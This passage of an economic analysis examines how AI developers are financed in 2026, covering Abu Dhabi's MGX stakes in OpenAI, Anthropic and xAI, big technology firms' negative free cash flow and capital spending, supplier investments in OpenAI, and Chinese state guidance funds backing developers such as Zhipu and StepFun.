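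The UAE money probably did more for OpenAI's share price. Without its largest investor, OpenAI would have had to raise less or offer a lower price. Selling $11bn of shares at a valuation of $1.25tn dilutes existing owners by less than 0.9%. At March's valuation of $852bn, the dilution would have been about 1.3%, which is still small. The embarrassment might have done more harm than the dilution, because later investors would have seen a fall in value shortly before a stock-market listing as a sign that the people with the best access to OpenAI's accounts were losing faith. Staff who hold shares would have noticed too.

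Large investors also attract others. A fund may invest several hundred million dollars only because another investor has committed billions. If the UAE had withdrawn, some other investors might have done the same, and OpenAI would then have lost more than the UAE's own contribution.

On the other hand, the UAE doesn't seem to have been willing to pay whatever OpenAI asked. MGX had finished raising a fund of nearly $50bn a few months earlier, so Abu Dhabi could have filled the whole $30bn round at the original price. It didn't, and the first instalment in November left OpenAI $9bn short of its reduced target.

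This shows that the UAE has limits when OpenAI is merely short of buyers at the price it wants. It is weaker evidence about what Abu Dhabi would do if OpenAI were about to collapse. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, backers find it hardest to refuse a rescue when they have ready cash and money already at stake, and MGX has both. Although no Gulf fund has promised a rescue, OpenAI's managers may therefore expect one and so spend more freely.

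### Do the funds want a profit?

MGX can make a good case that it is an ordinary investor. According to Dina, its fund of nearly $50bn includes money from global pension funds, large institutions and other sovereign funds in the region. Pension funds must pay retirees and don't benefit from Abu Dhabi's standing in the world.

MGX's investments have also done well. OpenAI was valued at $157bn when MGX invested in 2024 and at eight times that in November 2026, although each share has risen by less because OpenAI has issued many new ones. The firms that invested alongside MGX in that round, such as Thrive Capital and Fidelity, presumably wanted returns. A fund that cared only about returns might well have bought the same shares.

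However, outside investors restrain a fund less than one might expect. The model in the earlier example costs $10bn, has expected revenue of $8bn and is worth another $3bn to a government for strategic reasons. A government that pays for all of it expects to gain $1bn. If pension funds put up half the money in return for half the revenue, the government pays $5bn, expects $4bn of revenue and keeps all $3bn of the strategic value, so its expected gain rises to $2bn. The pension funds expect to lose $1bn.

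A state that controls a fund has more reason to make strategic investments when outside investors share the cost. Its contract with those investors limits how far it can go, and they won't join the next fund if this one does badly. MGX also invests its Abu Dhabi backers' money alongside the fund's, so it could in principle use state money for deals that outside investors would dislike.

The Gulf states have been open about wanting more than a financial return. Hancock reports that Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12% of its GDP by the end of the decade and that the UAE wants 40% by 2031. Small shareholdings in Californian companies won't contribute much to either target, but data centres, chips and local customers might, and OpenAI has been helping Abu Dhabi get all three.

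The largest project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre on a campus planned for up to five gigawatts. G42 is developing the campus with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, at a cost of around $30bn. The first 200 megawatts were due to start operating before the end of 2026. Dina reported in October that OpenAI was negotiating to buy more computing from the UAE while it was negotiating the autumn round. A few days before the first $11bn arrived, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) described agreements that OpenAI had signed with the Abu Dhabi government, its sovereign investors and its energy companies. According to 信報財經新聞, Altman and UAE officials announced a plan to transform the energy industry, which the UAE hopes will improve energy production.

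Income from renting computing to OpenAI could let Abu Dhabi accept a lower return on its OpenAI shares, as Amazon can. But the agreements don't prove that it did. OpenAI needs electricity and customers, and the UAE has both, so the two might have signed the same contracts even if MGX had never bought a share.

The price is better evidence, but it is mixed. SoftBank paid the same $1.25tn valuation as MGX, and Coatue, which has no data centres in Abu Dhabi to fill, was in talks to do so. That suggests the price wasn't absurd. But those two were reportedly discussing hundreds of millions while the UAE group was promising billions. The UAE seems to have been willing to invest more at that price, and the side agreements are a plausible reason, as is simple optimism. Gulf funds have been too optimistic about technology companies before. In 2017, Mubadala and PIF put large sums into SoftBank's first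 Vision Fund, which went on to lose heavily on the office-rental company WeWork.

### One fund, several rivals

OpenAI asked investors in its $6.6bn 2024 funding round not to fund five other companies, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, according to reports relayed in Arabian Business' *Abu Dhabi’s MGX participates in OpenAI’s record $6.6 billion fundraise*. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX, one of those investors, has since bought shares in Anthropic and xAI, so it now owns part of three competitors. If the request had worked, rich investors would have had to choose between competing developers, and the weaker developers might have struggled to find backers.

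In theory, this could make the race gentler. Suppose a developer can win $3bn of business, $2bn of it from a rival, by cutting short its safety tests and releasing a model early. Early release also brings a small risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, with an expected cost of $0.6bn to each developer. An investor who owns shares only in the first developer would want the early release, because the company expects to gain $2.4bn after that cost. An investor who owns equal shares of both companies would prefer the developer to finish its tests, because the two together would gain only $1bn, with the other $2bn moving from one to the other, and face an expected cost of $1.2bn.

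A common owner should dislike long contests as well. In the earlier war of attrition, two developers each lost $1bn a month in the hope of winning a prize worth $20bn. A fund that owned 5% of each would get $1bn whichever developer won. It would also lose $100m a month until one of them gave up, so it would want one to leave immediately.

But an owner needs influence to act on any of this, and MGX seems to have little. The $11bn that OpenAI raised in November bought less than 0.9% of the company, so MGX can't have gained many votes in that round, though it also has shares from earlier ones. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. MGX's main power is to decide whether to supply the next instalment of money.

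So far MGX has used that power to fund competing developers. In 2026 it invested in Anthropic in February and May and in OpenAI in March and November, and it took part in xAI's last round before the merger. An investor trying to reduce the number of competitors would not do this. MGX may think the market has room for several winners, which would make holding stakes in all of them a sensible hedge, or it may want good relations with whichever developer comes out ahead.

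Hedging of this kind should make MGX less inclined to rescue any particular developer. If Abu Dhabi mainly wants a close relationship with a leading developer, it will still have one if OpenAI fails and Anthropic doesn't. But the UAE has more reason to keep OpenAI going than its shareholdings alone would suggest, because OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE. If OpenAI shrank, Abu Dhabi would need another user for very expensive data centres. Anthropic or Microsoft might take the space, but perhaps not at the same price.

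### The Gulf's own models

The Gulf states also train models themselves, which could add competitors more directly than buying shares does. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research centre, makes the Falcon models. Falcon 180B was among the strongest open-weight models when TII released it in September 2023. MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, has worked with G42 on several models, and Humain offers a chatbot designed for Arabic speakers.

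Gulf developers are all followers. No Gulf model has reached the frontier of Epoch AI's index, and none of the six developers that Artificial Analysis counted near the top in July 2026 came from the Gulf. MBZUAI and G42 built K2 Think, a reasoning model they released in September 2025, on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is a good way to get a capable model cheaply, but it can't put developers ahead of the companies whose work they are adapting.

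Lack of money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to Gulf states entering the race themselves. The $3bn that Humain put into xAI would have paid for a substantial training effort in Riyadh. More likely, researchers and chips are harder to get than cash, and a share in an American developer buys access to better models sooner. If so, Gulf states are choosing for now to finance existing developers rather than compete with them. They could change their minds once the Abu Dhabi campus is finished, but much of its computing capacity is meant for foreign customers.

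### War and oil

Gulf states invested more abroad in 2026, according to the Fortune headline on Hancock's June article, despite fears in the US and Europe that a conflict involving Iran would make them invest less. The timing of MGX's deals is consistent with this. MGX invested in every large OpenAI and Anthropic round of the year, and closed its own fund at nearly $50bn mid-year.

The funds might still have invested more without the conflict. Fighting in the Gulf can raise the price of oil but also make it harder to ship, so a Gulf state could end up with more money or less. The one possible sign of strain is that Abu Dhabi turned to outside investors for the first time. Dina presents this as MGX becoming more like a global asset manager, and a state with plenty of cash might well seek outside money to make larger investments. But a state that was running short would do the same, and its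 fund would then have to pay more attention to what pension funds think a developer is worth.

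## Can technology giants still fund AI without regard to returns?

For years the largest technology companies paid for AI with profits from their other businesses, so they never had to convince outsiders that the spending was wise. But in the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than their operations brought in. All three have turned to investors or lenders, though this has barely slowed them so far.

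### Managers with too much cash

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers who have more cash than good projects tend to spend it anyway, and may waste it. Spending it makes the company bigger, which gives them more power and often more pay. If they return it to shareholders, they have less to control, and they must go back to investors and answer questions when they later want to build something. Jensen wanted to find ways to make managers "disgorge the cash" to shareholders instead.

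Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Rising prices in the 1970s left oil companies with a lot of cash, but demand was falling and new wells earned poor returns. The companies kept drilling and also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the owner of a department-store chain, and Exxon went into office equipment. Jensen cited evidence that oil companies' shares tended to fall when they announced more spending on exploration. He thought the threat of a takeover would help, and so would debt, because a company can't spend money on a bad project if it has to use that money to pay interest.

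Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash left over after a company has funded every project that should earn a market return. Companies subtract all capital expenditure, whether or not it should earn that return. Negative free cash flow by the companies' definition therefore doesn't establish whether they are overspending.

### How a good business carries a bad one

The $10bn model described earlier had a one-in-five chance of earning $40bn, so its expected revenue was $8bn. A company with $10bn to spare can build it without asking anyone, but the expected loss to its shareholders is $2bn.

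For a company with a healthy advertising business, borrowing to fund a model is almost as easy as using its own cash. The lender knows that advertising revenue will repay the loan even if the model fails, so it has little reason to ask whether the model is a good investment. A lender to an independent developer has to ask, because only a successful model would repay the loan. Suppose the developer wants to borrow $10bn for a model that has a one-in-five chance of success and would earn $40bn if it succeeded. The lender would have to be promised $50bn to break even on average, which is more than the model could earn.

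Buyers of new shares are harder to please, because they bear part of the loss if the company wastes money. They can protect themselves by paying less for the shares, which shifts the expected loss to existing shareholders. But they still have to invest in the company as a whole, so they can't buy a stake in Google's search engine without also buying one in its AI models.

A laboratory funded by a parent company is exposed to downturns in the parent's other businesses. The economist Owen Lamont found in 1997 that when the oil price collapsed in 1986, oil companies also cut investment in their non-oil businesses, although cheap oil had not hurt those businesses. An AI laboratory inside an advertising company could similarly lose its budget in a bad year for advertising, even if its research was going well.

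### Founders who can't lose a vote

Shareholders who dislike the spending can try to replace the board, but at Alphabet and Meta the founders can outvote them. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and most belong to its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. By the share counts in Alphabet's second-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026), Class B makes up 7% of shares and 59% of votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes. The founders can also block a takeover of either company. Amazon's and Microsoft's founders have no such control.

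In October Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, which it could use to buy companies, recruit researchers or raise cash (Hoffman 2026, *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*). Zuckerberg would keep 60.6% of the vote (Rijo 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*). Some shareholders have sued to stop the plan (Dina 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*).

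The new shares probably matter less to Meta's AI effort than the lawsuit suggests. Meta could already have raised about $700bn without Zuckerberg losing his majority, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). That is about five years of capital expenditure at the present rate. The plan would also help Zuckerberg pay a possible Californian wealth tax without giving up control, which may be the more pressing reason for it.

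### The cash runs out

The cash flow figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on the third-quarter results, and the spending plans come from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*.

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | 2026 capital expenditure planned in early 2026 | Planned in July | Planned in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5bn | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
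| Alphabet | −$9.1bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | −$2.1bn | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | +$18.6bn | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |

Amazon had a free cash outflow of $42.4bn over 12 months, according to its results release (Amazon, 2026). In the third quarter alone, it spent a net $75.9bn on property and equipment while operations brought in about $42.4bn (coincidentally the same figure), leaving an outflow of about $33.5bn, according to 董, in *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*. Analysts had expected an outflow of only $7.7bn.

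Based on the growth trends Epoch AI found, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 for these four companies and Oracle combined. That was about right, since the four had a combined shortfall of $26bn and Oracle's spending had overtaken its cash flow earlier. The same trends put that point in early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta, but both companies reached it sooner.

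One quarter's figures can mislead, though. Alphabet paid a European Union fine of $5.2bn and put $3.2bn into inventory, largely to supply customers with its own AI chips. Without those two items it would nearly have broken even. Microsoft's spending looks more restrained than it is because some of its suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

### Where the money comes from now

Alphabet announced in June that it had raised $84.8bn by selling shares, including $10bn worth to Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). According to its filing, it had received $49.6bn from share sales by the end of June. It received another $12.4bn in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It also borrowed about $85bn in the first nine months of the year. Alphabet spent $28bn buying back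 its own shares in the first half of 2025 but bought none in the first half of 2026.

Alphabet raised most of this money before it needed it for data centres. In the first half of 2026 its operating cash flow still covered its capital expenditure, with about $4bn to spare. The filing shows that it spent $34bn on acquisitions and other intangible assets and $22bn on securities that don't trade publicly, a category that would include any new investment in Anthropic. It kept another $25bn in the bank. A company that raises money early can keep building if investors later change their minds, so its need for outside money restrains it less than the totals suggest.

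Amazon has relied on debt. 董 reported that its long-term debt rose from $65.6bn to $173.1bn in nine months, and that its quarterly interest bill more than tripled to $1.7bn. Amazon's operating income in the quarter was still far larger, at $28.1bn.

### Investors object

Shareholders used to welcome AI spending. According to *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026), that ended in July, when Alphabet reported its first negative quarter since listing in 2004 and raised its spending plan again. The new range was $195–205bn, above the $187.8bn analysts had expected (S&P Global, 2026). Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in a day. Apple mostly rents AI from others, and its shares rose 15% that month.

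October was worse, with Alphabet's shares falling 12.64% on 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that it was the worst trading day in the company's history and cut its market value by about $500bn. Amazon's shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading.

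These falls look much like those of Jensen's oil companies, but spending wasn't the only bad news. Google's search revenue grew 12%, when analysts had expected 15%. Google's chief business officer said its AI search mode earned less from advertising, which had held growth back. If AI is reducing search advertising revenue, it is weakening the business that pays for it, and investors would have reason to sell even if they approved of all the spending on data centres. Microsoft also spends enormous sums, but its shares rose about 4% after its cloud business grew faster than expected.

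Credit agencies have been milder. Moody's warned in July that spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at six companies with about $460bn of direct debt, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Moody's still considered the balance sheets of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft very strong. 王 reported that S&P expects six large spenders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by about 2029.

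Oracle is the exception. Its capital expenditure reached 174% of its operating cash flow in the last financial year, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026), and S&P rates it one notch above junk. Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI, so lenders could slow OpenAI down by cutting back their lending to Oracle.

### Has market discipline returned?

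There is a good case that technology giants can no longer fund AI without regard to returns. Jensen worried about companies that could invest without facing the capital markets, but three of these four had to cover a shortfall in the third quarter. Reuters calculated, according to The Next Web, that capital expenditure at five large companies would rise by $1.57 for every extra dollar of operating cash flow between 2025 and 2027. If so, they will need more outside money each year, and will have to keep lenders and shareholders reasonably happy to get it. Meta is already moving money to AI from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual-reality business, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). It would have had less reason to choose between them when cash was plentiful.

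The companies' spending plans, however, show little sign of restraint. A week after Alphabet's July sell-off, Amazon raised its plan for 2026 by $20bn. In October, Alphabet and Amazon left their plans unchanged, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5bn, and Microsoft cut its figure by $5bn only because of late deliveries. Amazon plans to spend $220bn in 2026, up from $128bn in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase.

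But the October figures are a weak test of whether investors have any influence. The companies announced them before Alphabet's fall or within hours of it, so they could only have been responding to July. By then they had ordered most of the year's chips and buildings. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet had $924bn of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Alphabet has promised detailed plans for 2027 with its next results, and those will be a better test.

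Falling share prices will probably have little effect on technology giants' ability to fund AI unless lenders lose patience too. Before its shares had their worst day ever in October, Alphabet could have raised $100bn by issuing new shares equal to about 2.5% of those outstanding. Afterwards it would have needed only about 2.9%.

### Perhaps it is just a good investment

Cloud computing is growing so fast that much of this spending may earn an ordinary return. That would weaken both readings, which assume that investors would stop some of the spending if they could. In the third quarter, revenue grew 39% at Amazon Web Services, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Google Cloud's operating margin was 36%. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

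A crude calculation from Amazon's release supports this view. AWS earned $17.8bn of operating income in the quarter, up from $11.4bn a year earlier, or about $26bn more at an annual rate. That increase is 12% of Amazon's net spending on property and equipment over the past 12 months (about $211bn) and 22% of its spending over the 12 months before ($116bn). Since data centres take time to build, the right figure is probably somewhere in between. Either return would satisfy many ordinary investors, even though the spending includes warehouses and satellites that contribute nothing to AWS.

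The calculation depends on the profits lasting as long as the equipment. Alphabet expects its servers to be useful for six years, but faster chips could make them obsolete sooner. Some of the demand also comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay their cloud bills partly with money they raised from cloud companies. If those developers ran short of money, cloud growth would slow.

### OpenAI's $122bn round

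The clearest example of suppliers investing in their own customer is the funding round that OpenAI completed in March 2026. According to The Star's *OpenAI valued at US$852bil post-fundraise*, Amazon invested $50bn, Nvidia and SoftBank invested $30bn each, and everyone else invested about $12bn, including more than $3bn from individuals who invested through banks.

The two suppliers, Amazon and Nvidia, promised $80bn, or about two-thirds of the total. If they had not invested and everyone else had put in the same amount, OpenAI would have raised $42bn, slightly less than the $45bn it expects to burn this year. It would have avoided bankruptcy in the spring but would have been raising money again within months.

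Amazon at first held back $35bn, to be paid only if OpenAI listed on the stock market or reached artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most work). OpenAI has since postponed its listing to 2027, yet Lee reported that Amazon had paid in full by August. Either the published terms were incomplete, OpenAI met the condition in a way that isn't public, or Amazon waived it, which would be a textbook example of a soft budget constraint.

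### Why a supplier funds its customer

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10bn in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $4bn to make. The chipmaker has spent a net $4bn and owns shares priced at $10bn. If the developer could not have bought the chips otherwise, the deal is profitable even if the shares lose half their value. But if another customer would have paid $10bn in cash for the same chips, the chipmaker has in effect paid full price for the shares.

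The second case is probably closer to the truth, given how scarce computing was in October. But suppliers have longer-term reasons to invest. Amazon wants a large customer for its Trainium chips. Nvidia might sell far fewer chips if Google, which designs its own, won the race outright, so it has a reason to keep Google's competitors in business.

A supplier can also profit from a long contest, whereas a fund like MGX would like the losses to stop. In the earlier war of attrition, two developers lost $1bn a month each, for 10 months on average. If they spent all of that on one supplier's chips, and the supplier kept 60% as profit, it would make $1.2bn a month, or an average of $12bn over the whole contest.

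If the supplier covered half of both developers' losses to prolong the contest, it would last 20 months on average, but the supplier would keep only $0.2bn a month, or $4bn in total. It would be better off than if it hadn't paid only if the shares it received were worth more than $8bn. A supplier that wants only sales should let its customers raise the money elsewhere, so large investments suggest that it also expects the shares to be valuable or fears the consequences of losing a customer.

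The technology giants' stakes in AI developers have done very well so far. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4bn of pre-tax gains, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. Those gains were almost twice its operating income. Alphabet owns parts of Anthropic and SpaceX and also runs its own frontier developer. Amazon sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.AI through one cloud service, so it earns something whichever of them its customers prefer.

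These gains are mostly on paper. If a developer failed, its backers would lose both the value of their shares and a large customer, perhaps when they were short of cash themselves. They would therefore have more reason than an ordinary shareholder to rescue it, but less money to do so than they had a year ago.

### Meta: a parent that kept paying

Meta has spent heavily on AI for years without leading. Its best model in November was 21 points behind Anthropic's on Artificial Analysis' index. In April, when analysts asked about the return on Meta's AI spending, Zuckerberg called it "a very technical question". When Meta (2026) reported its third-quarter results, he called Muse Wonder, released that month, "our first frontier model".

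An independent developer with that record could not have raised anything like $140bn a year. But most of Meta's capital expenditure is for purposes other than Muse. Meta also uses AI to choose posts and target advertisements, and its revenue grew 26% in the third quarter. Investors who cared only about returns might well fund the spending on those uses.

Muse itself is harder to justify on present earnings. Meta says the model takes a lot of computing to run, but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make it profitable once sales are large enough. A venture fund might accept the same promise from a start-up, but probably not at this scale after so many years of trailing competitors. Zuckerberg has also shown with Reality Labs that he will support a money-losing business for a long time. It has lost tens of billions of dollars, and Meta is only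 now moving some of the division's budget elsewhere.

Meta's laboratory would probably still exist without its parent company, since Moonshot has a model with a similar score and no advertising business behind it. But Meta's laboratory would train on far fewer chips, and it might have fallen well behind before it could produce Muse Wonder. Meta's advertising money has therefore probably turned a likely follower into a company that could reach the frontier with one good model.

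### xAI: a parent that needs money too

xAI looks like a similar case, but the evidence is weaker. Investors, some of them from the Gulf, had put $20bn into the company only weeks before it merged with SpaceX, so they had not abandoned it. With its heavy losses, it would have needed to go back to them before long. The merger spared it from having to do so alone.

Unlike Meta or Alphabet, xAI's parent SpaceX can't fund AI from spare profits. S&P expects it to have negative free operating cash flow this year and next. But investors who want a share of SpaceX's rockets and satellites also have to help pay for its AI models, even if they would have refused to fund xAI by itself.

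SpaceX and Tesla, Elon Musk's car company, are considering a merger, according to 王. This would give the AI developer another business to draw on for funding, although Tesla's free cash flow in the third quarter was only $1.5bn.

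## Does Chinese state money keep more developers in the race?

The Chinese state owns part of several leading AI developers, but most of their money comes from founders, technology companies, private funds and stock-market investors. State money seems to have mattered most at Zhipu, which calls itself Z.AI abroad, and at StepFun, a start-up in Shanghai.

### How the state pays

The largest state fund in the field mainly buys into chipmakers. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, began its third phase in 2024 with registered capital of 344bn yuan (about $50bn), according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025). The industry and finance ministries then set up a national AI fund of 60bn yuan, as Ma and Tan (2025) reported in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*. The Big Fund supplied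 the money, and the new fund has 13 years to invest it (Zhang, 2025).

The national AI fund amounts to less than 5bn yuan a year. At the end of 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned capital expenditure of about 160bn yuan for 2026. The fund could help a small developer through a bad year, but it couldn't finance a frontier developer for long.

Local governments have many more funds. They also subsidise computing, often with vouchers that cover part of a start-up's bill. Shanghai offered 600m yuan of these vouchers in 2025. Government offices and state-owned companies also buy AI services. Zhipu was well placed to sell to them because it earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own servers.

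State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021 (Chen, 2026, *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*). Despite this share, the state does not own most of DeepSeek or Moonshot.

### From a city budget to a start-up

A guidance fund is public money that a government uses to draw other investors into industries it favours. China has used these funds since 2005, with private venture capital firms as partners (Wei, Ang and Jia, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*). By the end of 2021 it had more than 1,800.

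Shanghai invests through two layers of funds. The city owns funds of funds, which invest in other funds instead of companies. In January 2026 they chose six AI funds and planned to put 1.57bn yuan into them, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Other investors would bring the total to 9.1bn yuan. The managers of the six funds pick the companies, and they had already found 44 candidates in Shanghai, some of them working on basic models.

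The city therefore pays about a sixth of the total, but the rest isn't all private. Chinese documents call it "social capital", which includes money from state-owned companies and banks, according to a translator's note to the *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025).

Cities usually want the money spent locally, and many require a fund to invest some multiple of their contribution in the city. Shanghai planned to put 1.4bn yuan into four chip funds, which had lined up more than 3bn yuan of investments there. If ten cities each want their own model developer, ten developers may get funded even if the market can support only three. The State Council, China's cabinet, tried to limit this in its 2025 rules. It told governments not to set up duplicate funds or funds meant to attract companies to the area, and encouraged lower quotas for local investment.

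Other parts of the rules could soften developers' budget constraints. They allow follow-on investment to keep long projects going, and they say officials shouldn't judge a fund by the profit or loss of a single project or year. But the State Council was probably responding to excessive caution. Officials who fear blame for losing state assets avoid risky start-ups. Chinese investors, including state funds, also often make founders promise to buy back the investors' shares if the company doesn't list by a certain date, which gives those founders quite a hard budget constraint.

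### Who pays for each developer

DeepSeek's figures in the table come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, via 凤凰网. Moonshot's come from China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. StepFun's come from 凤凰网's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026).

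| Developer | Recent funding | Known state money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 50bn yuan in June 2026, 105.5bn yuan in October | About 2% of the June round, 27% of October's |
| Moonshot | Over $2bn in May 2026, $3.5bn in July | State-owned China Mobile in May, sum not public |
| Zhipu | Hong Kong listing in January 2026, about HK$4.3bn | About 2.8bn yuan from four cities' investment companies in 2025 |
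| MiniMax | Hong Kong listing in January 2026, about HK$4.8bn | No large stake known |
| StepFun | Over 5bn yuan in January 2026, about $2.5bn in May | Shanghai's and Hong Kong's state investment companies, sums not public |

Until June 2026 DeepSeek relied on money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang himself put about 20bn yuan into the company's first outside funding round, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Some people had expected the Big Fund to lead that round. All outside investors except the national AI fund, which invested 1bn yuan, had to give up their votes and promise not to sell for five years unless the company listed sooner.

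State investors paid about 28.5bn yuan of the October round. China Mobile and an entity under the brokerage Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7%, behind only Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to company records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. But DeepSeek had originally wanted only 50bn yuan, and would still have raised 77bn without state money. The private investors might have joined because the state did, since a company like Tencent has good reasons to please Beijing, but Tencent had already invested 10bn yuan in June, when the state contributed almost nothing.

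Moonshot also raised $3.5bn in July when it was looking for only $1–2bn, so it could probably have replaced China Mobile's money. Replacing it might have been harder in May, before the Kimi K3 model made Moonshot famous. The company's annual recurring revenue was only $300m in June, according to *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) attributes the plan to list in two cities partly to a need for cash.

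Zhipu is more likely to have needed state money. In 2024 it lost nearly 3bn yuan on revenue of about 312m yuan. The next year, investment companies owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai put in about 2.8bn yuan, roughly enough to cover another year of such losses. Without that money, Zhipu might have had to train less or sell shares cheaply before it could list. By June 2026 the stock market valued it at $95bn, according to Jiang, well above DeepSeek's $59bn. Its value had fallen to $66bn by September, but the cities still seem to have backed the kind of slow and profitable project that Dewatripont and Maskin say dispersed lenders tend not to fund.

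StepFun raised more than 20bn yuan in the first five months of 2026, about 17 times the revenue it expects for the whole year. Shanghai's state investment company has been one of its main investors since 2024. Tencent and several phone-industry manufacturers also invested, so StepFun might have survived without the city's money, though probably on a smaller scale.

Shanghai's backing has since become a liability for StepFun. On 4 December the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網 relayed a Reuters report that the company had suspended its Hong Kong listing. An anti-corruption investigation had brought down Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, and regulators were reviewing technology investments the secretary had supported.

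Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance fund their own models with money from their other businesses. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380bn yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. Tencent has also invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun, so, like Abu Dhabi's MGX, it owns stakes in competing developers. Across DeepSeek's two funding rounds, technology companies supplied about 42% of the money and the state 19%.

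The state also influences who else can invest. Regulators told several private companies to refuse American money unless officials approved it, according to an April Bloomberg report relayed by 鉅亨網. If the state turns other investors away, its own money becomes harder to replace, and a state fund can then be a marginal funder largely because of the state's own rules.

### Do state funds back weaker companies?

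Research on earlier start-ups gives some reason to think that Chinese state money keeps more developers in the race. *(Under)performance of Government Venture Capitalists* followed 8,106 Chinese start-ups that raised venture capital between 1991 and 2013. By 2018, those with government backers were less likely to have gone public or been sold. *Investing With The Government*, a field experiment in the Chinese market, also found that government-owned fund managers earn lower returns.

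These results don't prove that state funds choose badly. A fund with a strategic aim accepts lower returns on purpose, and it may choose companies that private investors avoid because the technology will take 20 years. It could also choose good companies and then harm them by interfering too much. The results may not apply to frontier AI either, because start-ups that raised money in 2013 were not trying to train models that cost billions.

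Guidance funds also do less for new companies than their purpose suggests. In 2018 about 74% of their investments were in expanding or mature companies, according to a VoxEU column citing researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. The researchers also found that the funds had raised and spent much less than planned. CSET's *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* draws on hundreds of Chinese documents, including audits and interviews.

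The evidence that public money delays exit comes from Chinese manufacturing. Between 1998 and 2007, subsidised manufacturers were significantly less likely to close than similar companies without subsidies. Among private and foreign companies, however, bigger subsidies had a weaker effect. Because a yearly subsidy differs from a single purchase of shares, these findings are more relevant to computing vouchers than to the national AI fund.

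### A shake-out that stopped early

By mid-2023 Chinese organisations had announced more than 100 large language models, in what the Chinese press called the war of a hundred models. No good count exists of how many still train their own, partly because some of the original hundred were light adaptations of other people's work. Of the six start-ups that investors nicknamed the AI tigers, which are easier to track, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun still train large general models, while 01.AI and Baichuan have stopped.

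Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who founded 01.AI, gave up on training very large models around the start of 2025, saying that only big technology companies could afford to continue. 01.AI began selling services built on DeepSeek's free models. State money did not keep Baichuan in the general race either. It raised 5bn yuan in 2024 from Alibaba, Tencent and state funds in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, but then narrowed its work to medicine, for which it still trains models. Light Years Beyond, another start-up founded in 2023, lasted about four months before its founder fell ill and the delivery company Meituan bought it.

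So China did have a shake-out, but it left five independent developers and at least three large technology companies still training.

### State support or cheap models?

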